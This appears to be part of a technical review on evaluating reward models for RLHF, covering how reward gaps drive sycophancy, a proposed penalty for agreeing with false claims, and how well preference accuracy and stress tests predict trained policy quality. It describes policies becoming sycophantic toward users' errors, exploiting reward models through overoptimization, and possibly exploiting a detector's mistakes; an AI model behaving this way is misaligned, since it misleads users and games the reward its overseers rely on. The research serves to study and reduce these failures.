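The theory starts from the KL-penalized objective described earlier. With penalty weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes it takes the starting policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let $t = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimization and $p$ the probability that the starting policy agrees with the user's error. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{t\,r(x,y)}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. After optimization, the probability of agreement is

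$$p_t = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

It rises if $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$ and falls if $m_1$ is smaller. When optimization is weak, $e^{tr}$ is close to $1+tr$, so $m_1-m_0$ is close to $t\,\Delta(x)$ and

$$p_t - p \approx t\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta(x).$$

For example, if $t=0.2$ and the gap is 0.5, agreement rises by about 2 percentage points when the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, but by only 0.1 points when it agrees 1% of the time. A biased reward model therefore does little harm to a policy that already almost always gives the right answer.

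Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Agreement then scores 0.95 higher on average. At $t=1$, $m_1$ is 2.7 and $m_0$ is 2.5, so agreement still rises. At $t=2$, $m_1$ is 7.4 and $m_0$ is about 221, so the policy almost always corrects the user. Likewise, a few very high-scoring sycophantic responses can increase sycophancy even though corrections score higher on average. A test that reports only the mean gap would miss both effects.

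Best-of-N sampling works in much the same way. Let $U$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. The chance that this response beats or ties with the other $N-1$ samples is $U^{N-1}$. Best-of-N increases sycophancy when the average of $U^{N-1}$ is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. As $N$ grows, this average depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses.

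Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to annotators. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices correctly, the mean gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This sign can differ from the majority preference. For example, annotators might choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairings and 1% of the time in the rest. They would then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be about −0.1, so the reward model would favour corrections on average.

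The authors conjecture that the bias is strongest when people label responses to their own prompts, because they may favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 23.4-point preference among Chatbot Arena users, who vote on replies to their own prompts, which is consistent with this conjecture. But those datasets differ in many other ways, and the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests.

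### Tests with best-of-N and PPO

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of their gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model from the one that had written the 128 responses. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

This result is partly expected, because if a reward model scores agreeing responses higher, choosing the top scorer will tend to select agreement. The experiment also shows that the score gap found in responses written under instructions holds for another model's ordinary responses, and that rare high scores didn't reverse the tendency to select agreement at the values of N tested.

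The evidence from policy-gradient training is weaker. Shapira and colleagues found that a publicly available, PPO-trained version of the same language model was more sycophantic than the original. They report only its overall rate across the prompts, so the result doesn't show whether sycophancy rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. It also doesn't show that the reward model used to train the PPO version had the gaps they measured.

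### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false claim. They look for the policy closest to the normal RLHF result, in KL divergence, that agrees with the user's error no more often than the starting policy did. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

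Under weak optimization, this is approximately the mean gap when the gap is positive, and zero otherwise. A separate penalty for every prompt would require a lot of resources and might not generalize, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false claim.

The penalty avoids the trade-off in the linear edit because it doesn't penalize agreement with correct users. But it needs a detector that recognizes both false claims and agreement with them, including implied agreement. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

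Even a perfect penalty only stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level, which may already be high. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. On every benchmark, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models were trained with DPO or a related method, without a separate reward model. The study therefore provides little evidence about any particular reward model, but it does limit how much of the problem a better one could fix.

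### From single prompts to whole reward models

The mean gap predicts the prompts on which a given reward model will make a policy more sycophantic. Choosing between reward models requires comparing how exploitable they are, and the share of prompts with a positive gap can rank them incorrectly even when sycophancy is the only concern.

Two hypothetical reward models give scores on the same scale. Model A has a gap of +0.1 on 40% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Model B has a gap of +2 on 20% of prompts and −0.1 on the rest. Model A's average gap is −0.56 and model B's is +0.32, although model A looks worse if we count the prompts on which each model favours agreement. With $t=0.2$ and a policy that initially agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, agreement falls by about 2.4 percentage points under model A and rises by 1.3 under model B.

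Shapira and colleagues studied only three reward models, which had similar shares of positive gaps, and didn't train a policy against each one. Fein and colleagues tested five but trained no policies against them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to comparing reward models, using generative judges. From thousands of values, they picked 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO under each set.

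After 1,000 steps, the policy trained with the emphasized value was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs. The average difference was small, with inappropriate agreement at 39.9% against 36.9%. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. Screening judges for a preference for sycophancy therefore predicted which way the trained policies would differ. But some of the instructions came close to specifying the behaviour. Those for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong". A developer choosing among ordinary reward models would face much subtler differences, and would also need to know how each model affects the rest of the policy's behaviour.

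## How well preference accuracy predicts the trained policy

A stress test helps a developer choose a reward model only if it predicts the trained policy's quality better than preference accuracy does. Published correlations between preference accuracy and policy quality range from below zero to 0.87, so there is no single baseline correlation for stress tests to exceed.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

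Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an early controlled test. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same preference data, but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each one. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

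$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\text{gold}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_{\text{gold}}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{gold}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_{\text{gold}}]}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings. A recovered gain of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative value means optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse. One minus the recovered gain measures exploitability.

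Wen and colleagues compared recovered gain with accuracy on RewardBench using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the reward models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. They call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy often recovered quite different shares of the gain.

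The PPO figure of 0.61 is also uncertain. In a follow-up on the KL penalty, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a penalty weight of 0.05. The original 0.61 apparently came from the same reward models, also with no penalty. The unexplained difference of 0.13 between 0.61 and 0.48 is large compared with the 0.19 that the researchers attribute to the penalty.

Random label flips also favour accuracy as a predictor, because they make some reward models noisier than others and accuracy measures noise well. Reward models from different developers also differ in systematic biases, such as a preference for lists, which accuracy can miss.

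### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues then varied the test set. With five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between random samples of responses. When they fixed the total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes annotators more comparisons than ranking two. When they fixed the number of comparisons instead, extra responses still helped for best-of-N, though the benefit faded quickly when that number was small, and they didn't clearly help for PPO.

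The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO changing the policy more, which means the reward model has to rank good responses correctly. Taking the test responses from the policy's own model did not reliably help. Compared with using RewardBench's original responses, it lowered the correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65.

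The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase some of the test prompts, but still evaluated the policies on the originals. As the share of paraphrased prompts grew, the correlation changed little for best-of-N but weakened steadily for PPO. The correlation also depended on the subject of the prompts. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in maths, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on any other subject. With PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with maths results.

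### If reward errors were only noise

Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would predict if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the gold scores have variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then a share $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ of any increase in the proxy score is real. They computed the link to accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula. For accuracy $a$,

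$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

About 10% of the increase is real at 60% accuracy, 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Under this model, a developer would need to know only the accuracy.

The best-of-N results did not fit the model well. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under any proxy as optimization increased. With another, it fell noticeably under nearly all of them, including proxies with similar accuracy. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that independent noise of this kind cannot cause such a fall. So even reward models that differ only in their flipped labels make errors that are not just independent noise.

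### RewardBench 2: good for best-of-N, unreliable for PPO

RewardBench 2 reports the highest correlation, a Pearson coefficient of 0.87 between reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the responses they picked. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model, on seven other benchmarks covering maths, code, factual questions and other tasks. They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less. The correlation is therefore likely to be lower for a strong policy.

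They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. It scored 54.1 on average before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, training data includes Tulu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
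| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap on RewardBench 2 had almost no effect on the trained policy. According to Malik and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) had also found that reward models with different accuracy produced similarly good PPO policies.

The three models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling. Yet PPO against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should descend from the same post-trained model. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same base model, so a difference in later training alone seems enough to limit the gains from PPO. The researchers repeated these runs with a smaller KL penalty, and the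 gap remained.

The paper doesn't establish why lineage matters. It reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, or from its relatives, which could be part of the explanation. It recommends applying the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run. If a policy improved and then got worse, the table shows only the improvement. The nine similar PPO scores therefore don't show that those reward models are equally resistant to overoptimization.

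### Human votes on trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human preference as the true reward. They trained language models against different reward models and collected votes on the results from a large crowdsourcing platform. They compared these votes with 12 metrics of reward model quality in 12 domains and used the findings to build a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE consists of human preferences. The other tests whether a reward model can identify correct answers to questions from existing benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, as *S2J* (2025) describes.

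Malik and colleagues published PPE scores for their own 17 reward models, and these scores would not have revealed the mismatch in lineage. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation with the PPO results is −0.29 for the human preference part of PPE and −0.72 for the correctness part. However, Malik and colleagues scored their policies on benchmarks, so this does not test how well PPE predicts human votes.

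### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Policy-gradient training depends on differences between scores, so if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

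Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses: a poor one, a fair one and a good one. Reward model A scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. The good response has an advantage of 0.01 under A and 0.63 under B, so at the same learning rate, B pushes the policy towards that response 63 times as hard.

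Training speed depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses, and therefore on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might clearly separate nonsense from competent writing but give almost equal scores to any two competent answers. Such a model would train a weak policy quickly and a strong one slowly. Razin and colleagues conclude that different policies need different reward models, and that no benchmark can identify the best one independently of the policy.

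GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt, which reduces this problem but also magnifies slight biases. The good response would have an advantage of 1.2 under A and 1.4 under B.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some reward errors do no harm and that others speed up learning. They analyze a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of responses to one prompt. Each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability. If the responses share no features, training changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

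$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the policy's average score.

If a reward model gives a poor response −3 instead of −1, and the policy's average is 0, the error usually doesn't matter, because training discourages the response in either case. An error on a response $y$ also has little effect if the policy's probability of producing it, $\pi(y)$, is close to zero. But the theorem behind this second claim covers only a limited training time. The probability below which a response is rare enough to ignore shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the theorem doesn't rule out overoptimization, in which long training makes rare responses common.

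The helpful errors are those that score mediocre responses too low. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the policy initially writes the best response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and each of three bad ones 15% of the time. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start of training under the true reward and under a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score.

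| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Rate of change | Proxy reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the logit of the mediocre response grows eight times as fast as the logit of the best one. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time and then improves very slowly, because it rarely samples anything else. With the faulty proxy, the policy shifts directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

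A reward model can also slow training by giving a middling score to a bad response that the policy already writes often, even though that response never gets the highest score.

Real responses do share features, which can make a helpful error harmful. If the mediocre response is similar enough to the best one, giving it a low score also pushes down the best response, and the policy may never reach that response.

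An experiment with a real language model gives the theory some support. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When following just one instruction earned half the reward, the policy learned only the easier one. When they rewarded it only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Removing the reward for mediocre responses can therefore help, but it is risky when good responses are rare.

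### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust preference accuracy. For pairs of a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, their harm-aware accuracy is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_{r,i}) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_{c,i}),\ \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average score of ten responses that the policy writes to the prompt.

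Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses an average score of 2.0, but scores the preferred response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.2. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will make both responses less likely. If the rejected response scored 2.4, both measures would count an error.

This rule can be too lenient. If the preferred response in the example is excellent, harm-aware accuracy will count the pair as correct even though a score of 0.5 will keep the policy from learning to write that response.

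### Four language models and 13 reward models

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with RLOO against each of 13 published reward models, three times per combination. They used ArmoRM, a reward model left out of training, as a stand-in for the true reward. They measured both kinds of accuracy on prompts from the training set, using labels from ArmoRM, and also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

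None of the accuracy measures tested reached a correlation of 0.4 with the increase in true reward. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores, rounded to one decimal place.

| Language model | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
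| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improved prediction only for the two Llama models, where the reward model that scored highest on it was also the best one. For Qwen, it was almost identical to plain accuracy. Qwen's base model has had no instruction tuning, so its own responses probably score so low that few rejected responses fall below their average. With 13 reward models, most of these correlations are too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from each other. The exception is the correlation of −0.9 for OLMo, where the reward models that did best on RewardBench 2 produced some of the smallest gains.

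For Llama-3.2-3B, the most accurate reward model produced a gain 26% smaller than the best one did. A reward model chosen at random would have produced a gain 25% smaller on average, so accuracy did not help in choosing one.

The effect of the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward depended heavily on the policy. It ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, sixth of the 13 reward models. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any reward model, 0.28, but made Qwen much worse. It also lowered Llama-3.2-1B's true reward by 1.9, while each of the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. When Shang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-1B on a different set of prompts, the average change was −0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.92 across the three runs, so even the same policy and reward model can give very different results from one run to the next. Accuracy on the training prompts did not predict these differences.

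Similar trends appeared with a different gold model and with a GPT model as the judge, so the weak correlations are not specific to ArmoRM.

### Why the correlations differ

The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's performance depends heavily on how much the reward models in a study differ in quality. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the Pearson correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the policy's score is 0.72, but without the three deliberately bad reward models it is −0.72. Accuracy reliably identifies terrible reward models, but developers usually choose among decent ones. The 13 models in Shang and colleagues' study all had accuracies between 78% and 86% on the training prompts, a narrow range for detecting a correlation. Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation for best-of-N among reward models trained on different amounts of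 data, from a tenth of the dataset to all of it, than among reward models of different sizes. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

The optimizer matters because best-of-N can choose only among responses that the starting policy already writes. Ranking those responses is close to what an accuracy benchmark measures. PPO and RLOO change the policy, so the reward model must score responses that the starting policy seldom wrote. The clearest example is the reward models built on Llama Instruct, which were the best of the 17 for best-of-16 but among the worst for PPO with the same starting policy.

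The choice of true reward can also raise or lower the correlation. Wen and colleagues trained their gold models from the same base model and data as their proxies, so the two probably shared many biases, which would not have counted as errors. Malik and colleagues used benchmark scores as the true reward. These levelled off near 60 for every decent, well-matched reward model, so there were few differences to predict.

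Small samples make this evidence harder to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It reports that accuracy on the benchmark strongly correlates with policy quality, but the Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, based on six reward models. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, measured on hundreds of pairs, and don't measure the uncertainty in the correlations.

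A correlation of 0.6 for a stress test would therefore mean little by itself. Preference accuracy had a higher correlation than that in Malik and colleagues' best-of-N study and a far lower one in Shang and colleagues' experiments. A fair comparison has to measure the stress test and accuracy on the same reward models, with the same policy, optimizer and true reward.

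## Whether stress tests predict the trained policy better

Few published studies come close to that standard. Wu and colleagues compared only two reward models, and the paraphrase test of Jeung and colleagues did about as well as plain pair accuracy. Shapira and colleagues' reward gap compares prompts, not reward models. Larger studies of chat, maths and answer-checking offer more evidence, but each omits part of the comparison.

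### Ten edits and 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues edited pairs from RM-Bench in ten ways. Five edits add noise to the prompt, such as typos or a random web link. The other five rewrite the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding detail or translating them. The table gives the paired effect sizes of the drop in preference probability on the chat pairs for five of the ten edits.

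| Edit | Models with a significant drop (of 26) | Range of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | 2 | −0.15 to 0.31 |
| Random web link | 13 | −0.17 to 0.53 |
| Synonyms | 20 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Longer, more detailed responses | 4 | −0.38 to 0.77 |
| Translation | 22 | −0.08 to 0.74 |

A negative effect size means the model became more confident in the better response. Some loss of confidence on translated text may be reasonable for a reward model trained mostly on English, but it counts as a fault in this test even if every ranking stays correct.

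Twenty-two of the 26 models had a significant drop for at least one edit, and 15 had significant drops for both prompt and response edits. (The paper's text gives the second number as 21, but its table shows 15.) Models that did badly on the prompt edits also tended to do badly on the response edits. The correlation was 0.90 on prompts that call for a refusal but only 0.47 in chat, so a model that handles typos and links well in chat may still be sensitive to rewritten responses. In maths and code, the edits had little effect on most models.

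### Ten reward models in PPO

Zang and colleagues then tested whether these results matter in training. They picked five reward models with low risk scores in chat and five with high ones, and used PPO to train two policies against each. One policy trained on clean prompts. The other trained on prompts with added noise and was instructed to write responses with the stylistic features from the test. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers on 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, format and language.

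Policies trained with noise tended to do worse, relative to their clean counterparts, when the reward model had a higher risk score. The Spearman correlation between the risk score and the noise-trained policy's win rate was −0.881.

Much of this result's apparent strength comes from the choice of models. With five models from each end of the scale, a test that separates the two groups perfectly but orders the models at random within each group would reach a correlation of about 0.76 on average, and 0.88 about one time in ten. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the risk score can tell very robust models from very fragile ones. It gives little evidence that the score can rank models within either group, which a developer needs to do after discarding the worst candidates.

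The win rate also doesn't measure how good the policies are. Suppose reward model A produces a policy that answers 80% of prompts well after clean training and 70% after noisy training, while reward model B's policies answer 50% well in both cases. The noise-trained policy would have a lower win rate under A than under B, even though A is the better choice. The correlation shows that a reward model's stress test results predict how much noise disrupts training with that model, but not that they predict the quality of the trained policy.

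Training also used the same kind of noise as the test, and the training prompts came from the same RM-Bench chat set. If random links disturb a reward model's judgement in a test, it is not surprising that they disturb training too. The experiment wasn't designed to answer the harder question of whether the test would predict failures that a policy discovers by itself in clean training.

Zang and colleagues also tested one rival predictor, the change in accuracy caused by the edits. Its correlation with the win rate was only −0.261 (p = 0.47), and the sign was unexpected, since models whose accuracy held up better had slightly lower win rates. They conclude that effect sizes are far more predictive than changes in accuracy. A plausible reason is that the effect size picks up small, consistent losses of confidence that never reverse a ranking. However, the comparison favours the risk score,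 because the researchers chose the ten models for their extreme risk scores, which widened the range of that predictor but not the other. They also didn't test plain accuracy on the unedited pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether either way of scoring the stress test predicts the win rate better than preference accuracy does.

### A measure of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues studied maths, where true reward is easy to define as whether the final answer is correct. They took 14 published reward models (nine classifiers and five process reward models) and used each to pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems. They did this with two policies, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model specialized in maths and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

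They needed a single number for how badly optimization goes wrong with each reward model. To get it, they fitted the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues to two curves. Let $f(d)$ be the gain in true reward at distance $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ when the true reward itself picks the solution, and let $g(d)$ be the gain when the reward model picks it. The degree of overoptimization is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(u)-g(u)|\,du}{\int_0^k f(u)\,du},$$

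where $k$ is the largest distance reached. If perfect selection raises accuracy by 40 points on average over this range and the reward model raises it by 10, then $\gamma$ is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the true reward does, and a value of 1 usually means that its choices bring no gain at all.

Despite its name, $\gamma$ does not require the true reward to fall. A reward model that delivers half of the possible gain at every distance has a $\gamma$ of 0.5, even if more optimization always raises the true reward. The measure is therefore closer to exploitability, which includes missed gains in true reward, than to overoptimization in the strict sense.

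When the policy was Mistral and the true reward was correctness, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 for a Skywork process reward model to 0.99 for a small OpenAssistant classifier. Measuring $\gamma$ took more than 500,000 solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that takes less compute and gives similar results.

### Sixteen ways to build the test

They built 16 test designs from the same maths problems. The designs differ in who wrote the correct and wrong solutions, how many of each there are, and how the test counts successes. "Beats all" means the reward model must score a correct solution above every wrong one. "Average of pairs" gives credit for each correct ranking. For seven of the designs, the table gives the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the test scores explain ($r^2$).

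| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | $r^2$, Mistral | $r^2$, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | Beats all | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Beats all | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from a random model | Beats all | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 style variants of one solution | Beats all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
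| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 from random models | Beats all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 3 style variants | 3 style variants (as in RM-Bench) | Average of pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from random models | Beats all | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The first row shows how uninformative a badly built accuracy test can be. The correct solutions, written by humans, average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the wrong solutions from GPT-4 are much longer, so a reward model can do well by preferring short solutions. The OpenAssistant classifier ranked 95.1% of these pairs correctly. After GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, raising their average length to 407 tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell to 20.2%.

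Most of the same researchers had reached a similar conclusion the year before in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. In their benchmark, RewardMATH, a reward model must score one correct solution above nine wrong ones, much like the last design in the table. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench's maths scores had almost no correlation with them. RewardMATH is also far harder. According to *AceMath* (2024), leading scores on RewardBench's maths section exceed 95%, but most reward models score about 30% or less on RewardMATH, where guessing would score 10%.

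### Why varied wrong answers predict better

The most relevant comparison for stress tests is between three style variants of one wrong solution, with an $r^2$ of 0.21 (a correlation of about 0.46), and three wrong solutions from different models, with an $r^2$ of 0.92 (a correlation of about 0.96).

The likely reason is that style variants repeat the same mistake. If a solution gets an exponent wrong and the reward model misses it, the model will probably miss it in the concise, detailed and markdown versions too, so the second and third versions add little information about its ability to judge maths. Three separate models tend to make different mistakes. In best-of-1,024 sampling, a reward model has to reject hundreds of wrong solutions to each problem, so a test with varied mistakes is closer to the real task. Using text embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, Kim and colleagues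 found that the wrong solutions from different models were nearly five times as diverse as the style variants.

Even one wrong solution per problem from a randomly chosen model gave an $r^2$ of 0.82, compared with 0.21 for three style variants. So the number of comparisons matters less than the variety of mistakes across the test set.

Style may not be the only cause, however. All the style variants came from GPT-4o, while the random models included several of about the same size as the two policies. A strong model's mistakes may look different from those the policies make. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead for this reason. The source of the wrong solutions clearly matters. With a single source and no style variants, $r^2$ was 0.50 for solutions from Gemma 2 27B and 0.68 for those from the weaker Qwen1.5 7B. Using several different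 mistakes by GPT-4o would separate the two explanations, but none of the 16 designs does this.

Kim and colleagues checked whether length differences between the styles were the problem. They compared correct and wrong solutions only within the same style, but removing the style mismatches didn't help, and $r^2$ fell from 0.41 to 0.34.

All 16 scores measure accuracy, so these results do not show that stress tests predict badly. A stress test would measure how much a model's rankings change when the style changes, for example by the gap between its easy and hard scores on RM-Bench. The low $r^2$ for style variants means that accuracy averaged over styles predicts $\gamma$ poorly, but a separate score for style sensitivity could still be useful.

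### An edit score and accuracy on the same reward models

Kim and colleagues didn't calculate such a score, but it can be calculated from their published results. Four pairs of designs keep the same wrong solutions and differ only in whether the correct one is the human version or GPT-4o's rewrite. Each pair amounts to an invariance test that edits one response. Since the solution is correct in both versions, a reward model's accuracy should barely change. The size of any change, in either direction, is a stress test score that can be compared with accuracy as a predictor of $\gamma$.

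The table gives Spearman correlations across the 14 reward models for the Mistral policy, calculated from the published scores. A positive number means that higher accuracy, or a smaller change, goes with a lower $\gamma$, which is the expected direction.

| Source of the wrong solutions | Accuracy with human solutions | Accuracy with rewritten solutions | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
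| Gemma 2 27B | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Random models | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The change score predicts the trained policy better than accuracy on the original pairs in the first two rows and worse in the last two. It does best on the RewardBench pairs, where accuracy is least informative because the correct answer can be identified by its length. With only 14 reward models, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of almost 0.3, so most of the differences between the columns could be due to chance. For the Llama policy, the change score's correlations were between 0.40 and 0.55.

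The change score detects the failure of the OpenAssistant classifier, whose accuracy fell by 75 points and whose choices were almost useless. But the score is nearly perfect for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier, which was 97.8% accurate before the rewrite and 98.1% after it, even though that model's $\gamma$ was 0.75. The Skywork model was poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones when both came from similar models. An invariance test can't reveal a lack of mathematical ability, which was a large part of why reward models failed in these experiments.

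In three of the four rows, accuracy on the rewritten pairs is the best predictor. This suggests that accuracy on a test set edited to remove giveaways may be more useful to developers than the drop in accuracy.

### From best-of-N to PPO

All of these comparisons use $\gamma$, which comes from best-of-N sampling. Kim and colleagues also ran PPO with ten of the reward models for the Mistral policy and nine for the Llama policy, and found that $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in the results. But those results hardly varied. The Mistral policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 test problems, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure, whereas the results in best-of-64 sampling ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%.

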